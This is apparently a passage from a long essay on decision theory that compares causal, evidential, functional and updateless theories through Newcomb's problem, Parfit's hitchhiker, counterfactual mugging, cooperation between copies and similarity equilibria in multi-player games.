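One-boxers win more than three times as much as two-boxers on average, even though two-boxers win $1,000 more within each category. One-boxers have the higher average because most of them belong to category 2, where the box is always full.

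Some evidence suggests that forecasts of this kind would work. In 1992 the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, but Neal reports that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Those figures are probably too high, since the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

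An FDT agent who understood this set-up should take both boxes. Her height and birthplace don't depend on the output of her decision function, so the forecast doesn't either, unless enough of the people in the trial rounds decided as she does. But one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers like her average $231,000, so the appeal to riches counts against her too. She can reply that most one-boxers belong to a lucky category, and that she would have gained nothing by one-boxing. This is a good answer, but CDT agents give the same one in the original problem. A defender of FDT therefore can't rely only on the fact that people who make a certain choice tend to be wealthy. She has to show that the predictor responds to the choice or to the reasoning behind it.

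### Scoring a theory by its effect on a population

Sjölander proposes a measure that makes this distinction without assuming FDT. He complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He takes the view of the policy-maker described earlier, and scores a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that people would get if the policy-maker made everyone follow it. In Newcomb's problem this comes to:

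E(U(d)) = 1,000 × P(two boxes under d) + 1,000,000 × (1 − P(two-box forecast under d))

The first term is the money from box A, and the second is the money from box B. Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition because a person's decision theory may also affect the forecast, so EDT can score higher there.

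He assumes that theories which always lead to the same act also lead to the same forecasts. On that assumption, FDT ties with EDT whenever both take one box. Unlike EDT and CDT, FDT also includes in its own calculation nearly the same test that Sjölander uses to decide between teaching EDT and teaching CDT. It favours one box when the output "one box" makes a full box more likely by at least 0.001 than the output "two boxes" does. An FDT agent therefore takes one box if the predictor can detect how people reason, and both if the predictor uses only traits like height. EDT recommends one box in both cases, provided the agent doesn't know her category, and CDT recommends two in both. An FDT agent with an accurate graph would therefore match the better of the two theories each time. I think this is a stronger argument for FDT than a comparison of bank balances, though it depends on her getting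 the graph right.

Causal theorists can still deny that the best theory to teach gives the right advice once the boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory should recommend its own use. CDT fails this test, since a CDT agent who could rewrite her own mind would give up CDT for future problems, though she would keep it for any Newcomb problem already under way. They add that a parent would be glad to hear that a daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that CDT advises agents to abandon it, but they hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he does not think this makes its advice right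 when following it costs them money.

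## Choosing a whole policy before seeing the evidence

An agent is dynamically consistent if she later carries out the plan she would have chosen in advance. CDT and EDT agents sometimes fail to, because they update before they choose. They discard the possibilities their evidence rules out, then pick the act that looks best given the possibilities that remain. A UDT agent instead compares whole policies using the probabilities she had before she observed anything (her prior). She then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what she sees.

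The two methods usually lead to the same act. Someone who plans the night before to take an umbrella if it rains does the same as someone who looks out of the window and then decides. The methods can lead to different acts when other people respond to what the agent would do in some situation and not only to what she actually does.

### When it costs money to update first

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem about a hitchhiker, and Yudkowsky and Soares add numbers to it. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't force her to pay, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

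Suppose she reaches the city. A CDT agent has nothing more to gain from the driver, so she keeps her money. An EDT agent keeps hers too, since she already knows that she is safe and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. From the desert, the expected losses look like this:

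Paying: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Not paying: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

In the desert, both agents would gladly bind themselves to pay, but once in the city they would want to get out of that commitment. A UDT agent pays because the policy of paying has the smaller expected loss.

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if the forecast is that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take box B alone. She can see one of two things and do one of two things in response, so she has four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they have these values:

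| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take box B alone | Take box B alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B alone | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents always take both boxes, so they can expect $11,000. The EDT agent would have taken one box in the original problem, but here she can see whether the money is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. She would therefore pay to be blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off.

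Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people would take both transparent boxes, though many would pay the driver. They suspect people answer differently because one story has a visible pile of money and the other has a death in the desert. They also mention that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. Taking both boxes betrays no one, so a person who cares about keeping promises could consistently pay the driver and still take both boxes.

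Schwarz finds the advice about transparent boxes hard to accept. The agent knows the million is there because she can see it, yet under FDT this is irrelevant, and she should consider what the box would contain if FDT recommended something else. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who would take both boxes nearly always see an empty box. That is true, but Schwarz's objection concerns someone who sees a full one.

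Comparing policies isn't enough if the agent has already updated on what she sees. Suppose she sees the full box and only then works out the four values in the table. She now assumes the box is full under every policy, so the two policies that take both boxes on seeing a full one yield $1,001,000, and the other two yield $1,000,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) says that to act as she would have committed to act, an agent must choose a decision rule and also stop conditioning on her observations. The paper therefore calls this "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". It adds that updatelessness makes no difference in a simultaneous game against a twin, because neither player observes anything before moving. Cooperation with a copy depends on the logical links that TDT adds to the graph, and UDT combines those links with updatelessness.

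An agent who chooses among policies can always imitate one who updates first, by selecting the policy that updating would have produced. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that the reverse isn't possible. So, judged by the prior, updating first can match the best policy but can't do better.

### Source code, input and output

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The AI can read its own source code, S. Its memories and sensory data form an input, X, and it has to choose an output, Y. For each possible Y, it works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X, and then it compares the results.

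Any program that runs S on X gets Y back. If another program contains different code that always gives the same output as S, the choice of Y also determines what that code returns. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program that is, so it keeps a list of the candidates it cares about.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule in a form close to this:

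EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

- E is one complete way in which the programs on the list might run.
- U(E) is how much the AI values that outcome.
- M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X.

The sum runs over every E, and the AI returns the Y with the highest total. Dai assumes that the AI has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities M. If the AI values what happens in each program independently of the others, its preferences reduce to a prior over the programs and a utility for each way a program might run.

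After receiving X, an ordinary Bayesian agent would assign zero probability to every program in which S never receives X, and would scale up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent doesn't do this. It ignores such a program only if nothing in the program depends on how S responds to X. If the program contains a forecast of S's response to X, the agent still gives the program its full weight.

A UDT agent can nevertheless learn from experience. Dai imagines someone drawing balls one at a time, without putting them back, from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores better for giving a high probability to the right colour. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. A Bayesian would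 give the same probabilities. The AI uses its prior to rank the policies, and the policy it ranks highest makes full use of the evidence.

Dai left two large gaps. Nobody knew how an agent should form beliefs about mathematics it hasn't worked out, or how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could have foreseen every situation.

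### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has already had her ride, but in a harder case from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the agent who pays gets nothing. A predictor she knows to be honest tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails.

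Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of:

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

The policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays, even though she knows that the coin has already landed tails and that she will never receive the $10,000. Nesov rules out the usual ways to avoid the problem. The predictor won't come back to play again, and the agent can't console herself with a parallel world where the coin landed heads. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to somebody else if she refused, but she first heard of the game after the toss.

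CDT and EDT agents both refuse, at least if they are sure that the request is real. Yudkowsky thought that TDT could handle Parfit's hitchhiker, but said in 2009 that he had no general theory that recommended paying here. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes updateless theories from versions of TDT that update by which problems are fair. In a fair problem for a version of TDT that updates, the agent's payoff depends only on how she responds to what she actually observes, while for an updateless theory it may also depend on how she would have responded to other observations.

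Dai writes the game as a program with two branches. In the losing branch, the program runs S and deducts $100 if S pays. In the winning branch, it forecasts what S would do in the losing branch and adds $10,000 if it predicts that S would pay. S's output therefore affects the payoff in both branches, and the AI gives each branch a weight of one half. If the forecast is right with probability p whether or not the AI would pay, paying is the better policy when 5,000 × (2p − 1) is more than 50, so p only has to exceed 0.505.

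A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets remain, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably feel that they should pay Bob back, even though they now know the ticket was worthless. Other readers objected that you have a friendship with Bob to protect and want him to do the same again. They added that Bob might have handed over the winnings even if he knew you would never repay a loss. Because Bob's case differs from the predictor's in these ways, the intuition about Bob gives only limited support to paying the predictor.

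*Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent game in which nobody forecasts the agent's behaviour in advance. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives to the card being high. If she shows only low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p stays at 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. When she holds a low card, she would lose less by showing it, so she can keep her cards secret only if she follows the policy that was best before she looked.

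A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging strengthens the case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays on both sides always ends up $9,900 richer. A CDT agent refuses on both sides, because she reasons that paying after one result can't change what she would have done after the other, and she always ends up with nothing. In Nesov's version, an agent who refuses does better than one who pays when the coin lands tails, but in this version the agent who pays does better whichever way it lands.

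The advice to pay depends on the agent's prior beliefs about games she isn't playing, however. Another reader imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Let r be the prior probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and refusing is worth $10,000 × r, so the agent should refuse if r is above about 0.33. She can't ignore the second predictor even after meeting the first, since she is supposed to choose her policy by the prior. The best answer in the discussion was that a predictor who rewards refusal is no more likely than one who rewards payment, so the two roughly cancel out. This seems reasonable, but the agent still has to rely on her prior, and a policy that rests on a bad prior could be disastrous.

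A CDT agent might also pay if she thought, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, that she could be the predictor's simulation. If she gives that a probability of one half, and the simulation cares about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even by causal reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine this idea under several ways for an agent to form beliefs about where she is, including one that involves no simulations. They prove that, under certain conditions, CDT then permits the policy that was best in advance. CDT may permit other policies too, so the result doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will choose the best one.

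### Why Dai revised the theory

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1, chooses an output only for the input the agent has received. Dai had assumed that outputs chosen this way for different inputs would be coordinated, but found in 2010 that they might not be.

Suppose someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, they get $10 each, and otherwise they get nothing.

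Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2. A and B are both worth nothing if it assumes copy 2 will make the same choice, and both worth $10 if it assumes copy 2 will make the opposite choice. Either way it is indifferent, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. UDT 1 can succeed if its mathematical intuition already includes the belief that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, but the theory doesn't provide that belief.

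The revised version, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside at first and scores whole policies. In McAllister's notation, where f is a policy:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, which we can call f*, and only then looks up f*(X), the action that it assigns to the input X. In the example there are four policies:

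| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the second row, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they collect the money.

UDT 1.1 requires far more computation than UDT 1. An agent that has made ten yes-or-no observations could have received any of 1,024 inputs. If it has two possible actions, UDT 1 compares two outputs for the input it received, while UDT 1.1 compares 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. UDT 1.1 is therefore better understood as a definition of the best choice than as a program that anyone could run.

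### A thousand numbered agents

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, published on LessWrong on November 12, 2026 (loops, 2026), shows how much a shared policy can be worth and what it requires of the agents. It describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate and who each care only about their own money. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000. Volunteers get nothing.

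If the agents all have the same information and no source of randomness, they all do the same thing. Each loses $1 if they all volunteer and gets nothing if none of them do, so nobody volunteers.

Now suppose that each agent can use its own random numbers and volunteers with probability v. The average payoff per agent is:

1,000,000 × (1 − v) × (1 − (1 − v)^999) − v

This is highest when v is about 0.69%, and the average is then about $992,000. Around seven agents volunteer in a typical round, and each gives up $1,000,000, which lowers the average by about $6,900. The roughly 0.1% chance that nobody volunteers lowers it by another $1,000.

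The agents can do better if each has a serial number from 1 to 1,000 and knows it. An agent that chooses a whole policy can assign volunteering to one number. The volunteer loses $1 and the other 999 agents get $1,000,000 each, an average of about $999,000. CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. According to loops, it isn't clear what a version of FDT that chooses single acts would do, but it would probably treat agents with different numbers as independent and so never volunteer either.

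There are 1,000 equally good policies, one for each possible volunteer, and FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it doesn't include a rule for choosing among them. The agents therefore have to break the tie in the same way. Suppose some pick the lowest number and others pick the highest, and each assumes everyone shares its rule. If agent 1 picks the highest number and agent 1,000 picks the lowest, nobody volunteers and all the money is lost. If agent 1 picks the lowest and agent 1,000 picks the highest, two agents volunteer when one would have been enough.

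The tie-breaking rule also mustn't depend on an agent's own number. If every agent picked the lowest number other than its own, agent 1 would wait for agent 2 and everyone else would wait for agent 1. Identical deterministic agents avoid this if they settle on a policy before they take their numbers into account. Separately designed agents have no such guarantee, even if they all follow UDT. A reader of loops's post questioned whether a good theory should need such an arbitrary choice, or whether the agents should just toss coins. With these payoffs, tossing coins would cost them about $7,000 each.

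The policy is best on average for an agent that doesn't yet know its number, but it takes no account of how evenly the agents share the money. An agent that already knows its number may not want to adopt the theory. Suppose the tie goes to the lowest number, and agent 1 follows CDT and is deciding whether to become an FDT agent. If it does, it will certainly lose $1. If it stays with CDT, it loses nothing, and if the others find out and choose someone else, it gets $1,000,000. The other 999 agents would be happy for it to join. As loops points out, a CDT agent would likewise refuse to become an FDT agent once the coin in counterfactual mugging had landed against it.

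### Commitment or rational choice

Many people agree that the hitchhiker should bind herself to pay if she can, but deny that paying is rational once she is safe. They could accept most of UDT's advice by treating it as a theory of commitment. On this reading, a sensible person makes one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance, though rivals with the same idea could race to commit first. The hitchhiker pays when she reaches the city because she has bound herself, much as someone who resolved last night to get up early may do so even though she would now prefer to stay in bed.

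CDT or EDT could then still be the correct theory of rational choice. The commitment would make one's later self act irrationally when that is worthwhile. This view doesn't require the hitchhiker's payment in the city to influence the driver's decision in the desert. It also fits some causal theorists' concession that a rational agent would choose to stop following CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. They call separate commitments for each occasion "inelegant, expensive, and impractical", because an agent has to foresee each problem and may have to pay to bind herself. They also prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses. One general commitment would avoid most of the expense, so this part of the dispute seems to be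 largely about the word "rational".

But a commitment takes effect only once the agent makes it, and UDT has no such limit. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an AI that follows CDT and will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before it is copied, the AI would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too. If its first chance to do so comes after the copying, it declines, because rewriting itself would no longer change the copy. The CDT agent's commitments therefore don't protect it against anyone who already has its original code. This could matter a great deal for a computer program, but it probably matters little for people, since nobody has modelled them closely enough to exploit this limit.

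The two readings also give different advice to someone who has never thought about commitments and first hears of counterfactual mugging when the predictor asks for her $100. On the commitment reading, she has no reason to pay because she never bound herself, but UDT still recommends paying. A critic can fairly ask why she should follow a plan she never made. Defenders of UDT can answer that the predictor forecast what she would do without any commitment. If she would refuse, the predictor would have given her nothing had the coin landed heads.

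## Why one decision is counted for every correlated copy

An agent who follows TDT or UDT counts her decision once for every place where her computation runs. If a thousand machines run it, she compares the outcome of all thousand doing one thing with the outcome of all thousand doing another. The case for counting the other machines is strongest when they run exact copies of her computation and weakens as the copies become less exact.

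### The argument in steps

Suppose that two computers run the same deterministic program and receive exactly the same input. Each copy has to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff. The argument for cooperating goes like this:

1. The copies run the same computation on the same input.
2. A deterministic computation gives the same output every time it runs on the same input.
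3. So, unless a machine breaks down, the copies will act alike.
4. Each copy knows this, but doesn't yet know what they will do.
5. An agent who is comparing her options should leave out any outcome that she knows cannot happen.
6. So each copy should compare only the outcomes in which all act alike.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, counting one decision for both copies removes the two outcomes in which one copy gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they cooperate.

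The program has a fixed output, so one of the two remaining outcomes is also impossible, as Yudkowsky accepts. An agent who hasn't finished deciding can't tell which one, so she has to consider both. But she can already tell that the copies won't act differently.

The same steps apply to larger groups. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Hofstadter in which 20 people each submit either C or D. Submitting C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and submitting D adds $5 to the player's own. If the players are exact copies, they all submit the same letter, so each gets $38 if they choose C and $5 if they choose D. A player who chooses C gains nothing from her own submission, so her $38 comes entirely from the 19 others who made the same decision.

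This reasoning applies even if the copies don't care about each other. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who believe in "my country right or wrong". They hold the same principle but want different things. Two selfish copies likewise disagree about who should get the money, but they can still expect to make the same choice.

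An agent who doesn't know which copy she is must avoid counting the other copies twice. Armstrong discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget the first waking. Some philosophers think that when she wakes she should give tails a probability of 1/2. Others say 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

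Suppose that at each waking she can pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about her total winnings. An evidential chooser who gives tails a probability of 1/2 counts both purchases:

0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x

A causal chooser who gives tails a probability of 2/3 counts only the ticket in front of her:

2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x

Both will buy at any price below about 67 cents. Armstrong notes that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions. But if she uses the probability of 2/3 and also counts both purchases, she will pay up to 80 cents. At 75 cents, she would lose an average of 12.5 cents per run of the experiment.

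### Lewis's reason for defecting anyway

Lewis would defect however alike the two players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. He grants that people who cooperate with a like-minded partner are justified in expecting cooperation in return. But he argues that the partner will cooperate or not regardless of what he does, and that he is better off defecting in either case.

He rejects the fifth of the six steps. As a causal theorist, he holds the other player's act fixed when he imagines choosing differently. On this view, if two copies cooperate and get 3 each, either of them would have got 5 by defecting, even though no copy in that position ever gets 5.

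This leads a CDT agent to rank her options by amounts that she doesn't expect to receive. In a version of the twin dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that her twin will cooperate. She then calculates:

EU(cooperate) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

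EU(defect) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Yet she knows that if she cooperates she will leave with $1,000,000, and if she defects she will leave with $1,000. A causal theorist can reply that the calculation compares what each act would cause and is not meant as a forecast. This position is consistent, but it requires her to reject an act that she knows would be followed by a much larger payment.

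Neal's suggestion that a participant might be the predictor's simulation doesn't help CDT in this case. A selfish copy may not know which of the two computers she is running on, but under CDT she should defect on either one.

### Whether one twin controls the other

Some philosophers reply that an agent does have a kind of control over her exact copy. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a deterministic universe with two halves that mirror each other. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double in the other half does the same. He doesn't cause the second death, because his double throws the second stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it is just as good as causing if one wants a second bird dead.

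The double also quasi-causes what Leslie does. Quasi-causing can even reach into the past. If a predictor has a computer model of Leslie that runs faster than he does, his choice today quasi-causes the choice the model has already made. Leslie thinks this explains why someone facing a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem should leave the $1,000.

In Leslie's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner sits opposite a screen that shows a computer replica of him. He gains a thousand minutes of freedom if both push a button marked CONFESS, and a million if both push DON'T. Before choosing, he bites his tongue, waves his arms and lunges at the buttons, and the replica copies every movement. Leslie doubts that anyone who had watched this would push CONFESS on the grounds that the replica's choice is causally independent.

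He also argues that dominance reasoning can look convincing where it is plainly wrong. Suppose an actor instead of a computer is imitating the prisoner, and very occasionally makes a mistake. The prisoner could still draw a four-cell table and see that CONFESS earns him an extra thousand minutes in each column. He would be foolish to act on it, because his choice nearly always determines which column he is in.

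A causal theorist will agree about the actor, because what the prisoner does causes the actor's imitation. The example shows that a dominance table is misleading when the columns depend on the rows, but it doesn't show that dependence without causation should count. For that, Leslie relies on the claim that if he were to throw a stone, his double would throw one too. Lewis would deny this claim, because he holds the double's act fixed when he asks what would have happened if Leslie had acted differently. They can disagree about this even if they agree about everything that will actually happen.

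The idea of control is less strange if free choice is compatible with determinism, as Leslie believes. In a deterministic world, earlier events have already settled what a person will do, yet we say it is up to her. If so, what another machine does when it runs the same computation may also be up to her. But she can't make the copy do anything she doesn't do herself, so she can never use it to get the payoff of 5.

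### Three grounds for correlation

An agent's choice may be correlated with another agent's choice or with some other event for different reasons, and decision theories disagree about which reasons matter.

| Ground for the correlation | Example | EDT | TDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Two copies of one program | Counts it | Counts it | Ignores it |
| Common cause | A gene behind both gum-chewing and abscesses | Counts it, unless the agent already has the evidence that her choice would give | Ignores it | Ignores it |
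| Statistical likeness | People of the same age and birthplace who tend to choose alike | Counts it, with the same exception | Ignores it, unless it is a sign of shared reasoning | Ignores it |

Exact copies also have a common cause, since somebody made them from the same original, but that explains only part of their connection. An observer could inspect both copies completely and still learn what one will do by watching the other, as with the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. By contrast, once a person knows whether she carries the gene, she learns nothing more about her throat from her decision to chew gum.

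The difference between shared computation and statistical likeness matters most when an agent knows only how often two programs agree. Suppose two shops' pricing programs make the same choice on 90% of days. They might run the same software, or they might be different programs that both follow the price of oil. An EDT agent can use the 90% figure without knowing the explanation, provided the figure still holds given everything else she knows. A TDT agent needs the explanation, because if the programs only respond to the same oil price, a different output from her program would not change the other shop's price.

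An agent's choice is evidence only about others who act for the same reasons. Oesterheld points out that it would be fruitless to cooperate because "my cooperation is evidence that others will cooperate" if the other players are 19 people known for making fun of that argument. He also explains why a player called Dennis can't do better by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about Dennis, so if they reason as he does, each will make an exception for herself, and everyone will defect.

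### When the likeness is partial

Real agents are rarely exact copies, so the fifth step no longer removes the outcomes in which they act differently. It only makes them less likely. An evidential chooser can take this into account by giving each outcome its probability. Let p be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as she does, whichever choice she makes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she calculates:

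EU(cooperate) = p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

EU(defect) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 7p > 5, so p, the chance that the two players choose alike, must be above 5/7, or about 71%. Two players who tossed coins would match half the time, so she needs a partner who is much more like her than a stranger would be.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Leslie thinks imperfect replicas call for parallel reasoning, and says he could have good reason to push DON'T even if the actor failed to imitate him 8%, 35% or 49% of the time. He is right about these failure rates on the evidential calculation when a million minutes are at stake against a thousand, because the threshold is then 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a replica that failed 35% of the time would not be reliable enough.

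Because the threshold can be so low, Lewis thinks that two people who are only somewhat alike can face a genuine Newcomb problem. He calls prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". If he is right, CDT and EDT disagree about real-life cases as well as stories about perfect predictors. But p has to be the chance of matching given everything the agent knows, and people usually know a good deal about how others behave. Their own choice may therefore give them very little further evidence about what the other person will do.

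### The similarity equilibrium

The calculation with p assumes that a player who doesn't match does the opposite. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, make a different assumption. They start from a strategy that everyone is already following and ask whether any player would gain by switching to another. If one player switches, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps to the original strategy. The original strategy is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if no switch is profitable on that assumption:

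u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s) for every alternative s′

Here s is the strategy both players follow, s′ is the alternative, and u is a player's expected payoff given her own strategy, written first, and the other player's. The expression b × s′ + (1 − b) × s means the other player follows s′ with probability b and s otherwise. The definition covers games in which all players have the same options and payoffs.

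When b is 0, no one else switches when one player does, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her strategy alone. When b is 1, everyone switches together, so the players must be following the shared strategy that is best for them all. Values between 0 and 1 describe players who are partly alike.

Take the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and suppose that both players are cooperating. A player who switches outright to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too, which has probability b, and 5 if not, so she expects 5 − 4b. This is more than the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation only if b is below 1/2. Cooperation is therefore stable against outright switches when b is at least 1/2, but this doesn't show that it is stable against other changes in strategy.

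But strategies can be mixed, which means that a player can choose at random. Suppose she considers defecting with a small probability e. If the other player makes the same switch, he also defects with probability e, but he uses his own random numbers. The two will then rarely defect at the same time. Compared with always cooperating, her expected gain is:

e × (2 − 3b) − b × e²

When e is very small, the second term hardly matters, so she can gain by switching whenever b is below 2/3. At b = 0.6, for instance, always defecting would lower her average payoff by 0.4, but defecting one time in six would raise it by about 0.017. Cooperation is therefore stable only when b is at least 2/3.

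Now suppose that both players are defecting, and one considers cooperating with probability e. Her expected gain is:

e × (4b − 1) − b × e²

Some small e makes this positive whenever b is above 1/4, so defection is stable only up to that point. Between 1/4 and 2/3 the equilibrium is mixed:

| Value of b | What both players do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | Defect |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | Cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) |
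| 2/3 to 1 | Cooperate |

At b = 1/2, for example, each player cooperates two times in three.

Kundu and colleagues mostly use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give a single threshold of 1/2. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so small switches are no more tempting than complete ones. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, lowers the threshold to 1/5. The players don't need to be as alike because each gains more from the other's cooperation.

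A statement such as "the other player is 70% similar to you" is therefore ambiguous. If it means that p is 0.7, an evidential chooser facing payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 should defect, since she expects 2.2 from defecting and 2.1 from cooperating. If it means that b is 0.7, cooperation is the only equilibrium. The answers differ because, when everyone is cooperating and b is 0.7, a player who keeps cooperating is certain to match the other, and only a player who switches has a 30% chance of not matching.

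The concept doesn't settle whether cooperating is rational. Kundu and colleagues offer it mainly as a description of how AI agents might reason, and say that a causal decision theorist who saw the similarity as mere correlation would still defect at any b. The concept also gives no answer in some games. Every game with two players and two actions has such an equilibrium, but they construct a game with three actions that has no such equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

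### Why larger groups find it harder

When one player switches her choice in a game with more than two players, each of the others may or may not switch with her. Kundu and colleagues treat these as independent events, so if a player is 50% similar to each of two others, there is a 25% chance that both will switch with her. With n players and the same similarity b between every pair, the chance that all the others switch with her is b^(n − 1).

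From this they prove a limit on how bad an equilibrium can be. Let R be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium, her payoff falls short of what she would get from the best shared strategy by at most:

R × (1 − b^(n − 1))

The proof uses the worst case whenever the switch is not unanimous, so the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With b at 0.9, the loss is at most 10% of R for two players, 61% for ten and almost 100% for a hundred. To keep the bound at 10% for a hundred players, b would have to be about 0.999.

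A public goods game gives an exact threshold. Each player can contribute one unit to a common pool. The pool is worth more than the contributions by a factor α, which is above 1 but below n, and all the players share it equally. A player who contributes alone gets back only α/n of a unit, so contributing costs her more than it returns. Kundu and colleagues show that everyone contributes in equilibrium if b is above:

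(n − α) / (α × (n − 1))

With α at 1.5, the threshold rises as follows:

| Players | Value of b above which everyone contributes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.66 |

It rises because each contribution is divided among more people, but it never goes above 1/α, which is about 0.67 here. So some large groups don't need near-perfect likeness, even though the general guarantee requires it.

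In some games, a larger group makes cooperation easier. In the game with the letters C and D, each cooperator gives $2 to every other player, however many there are. If a player's switch to C means that each of the other n − 1 players also switches with probability b, she gains an expected $2 × b × (n − 1) and gives up $5. To come out ahead, she needs b to be above 5/6 with four players, but only above 5/38, or about 13%, with 20. The effect of group size depends on whether the benefit each player gets from another's cooperation shrinks as the group grows.

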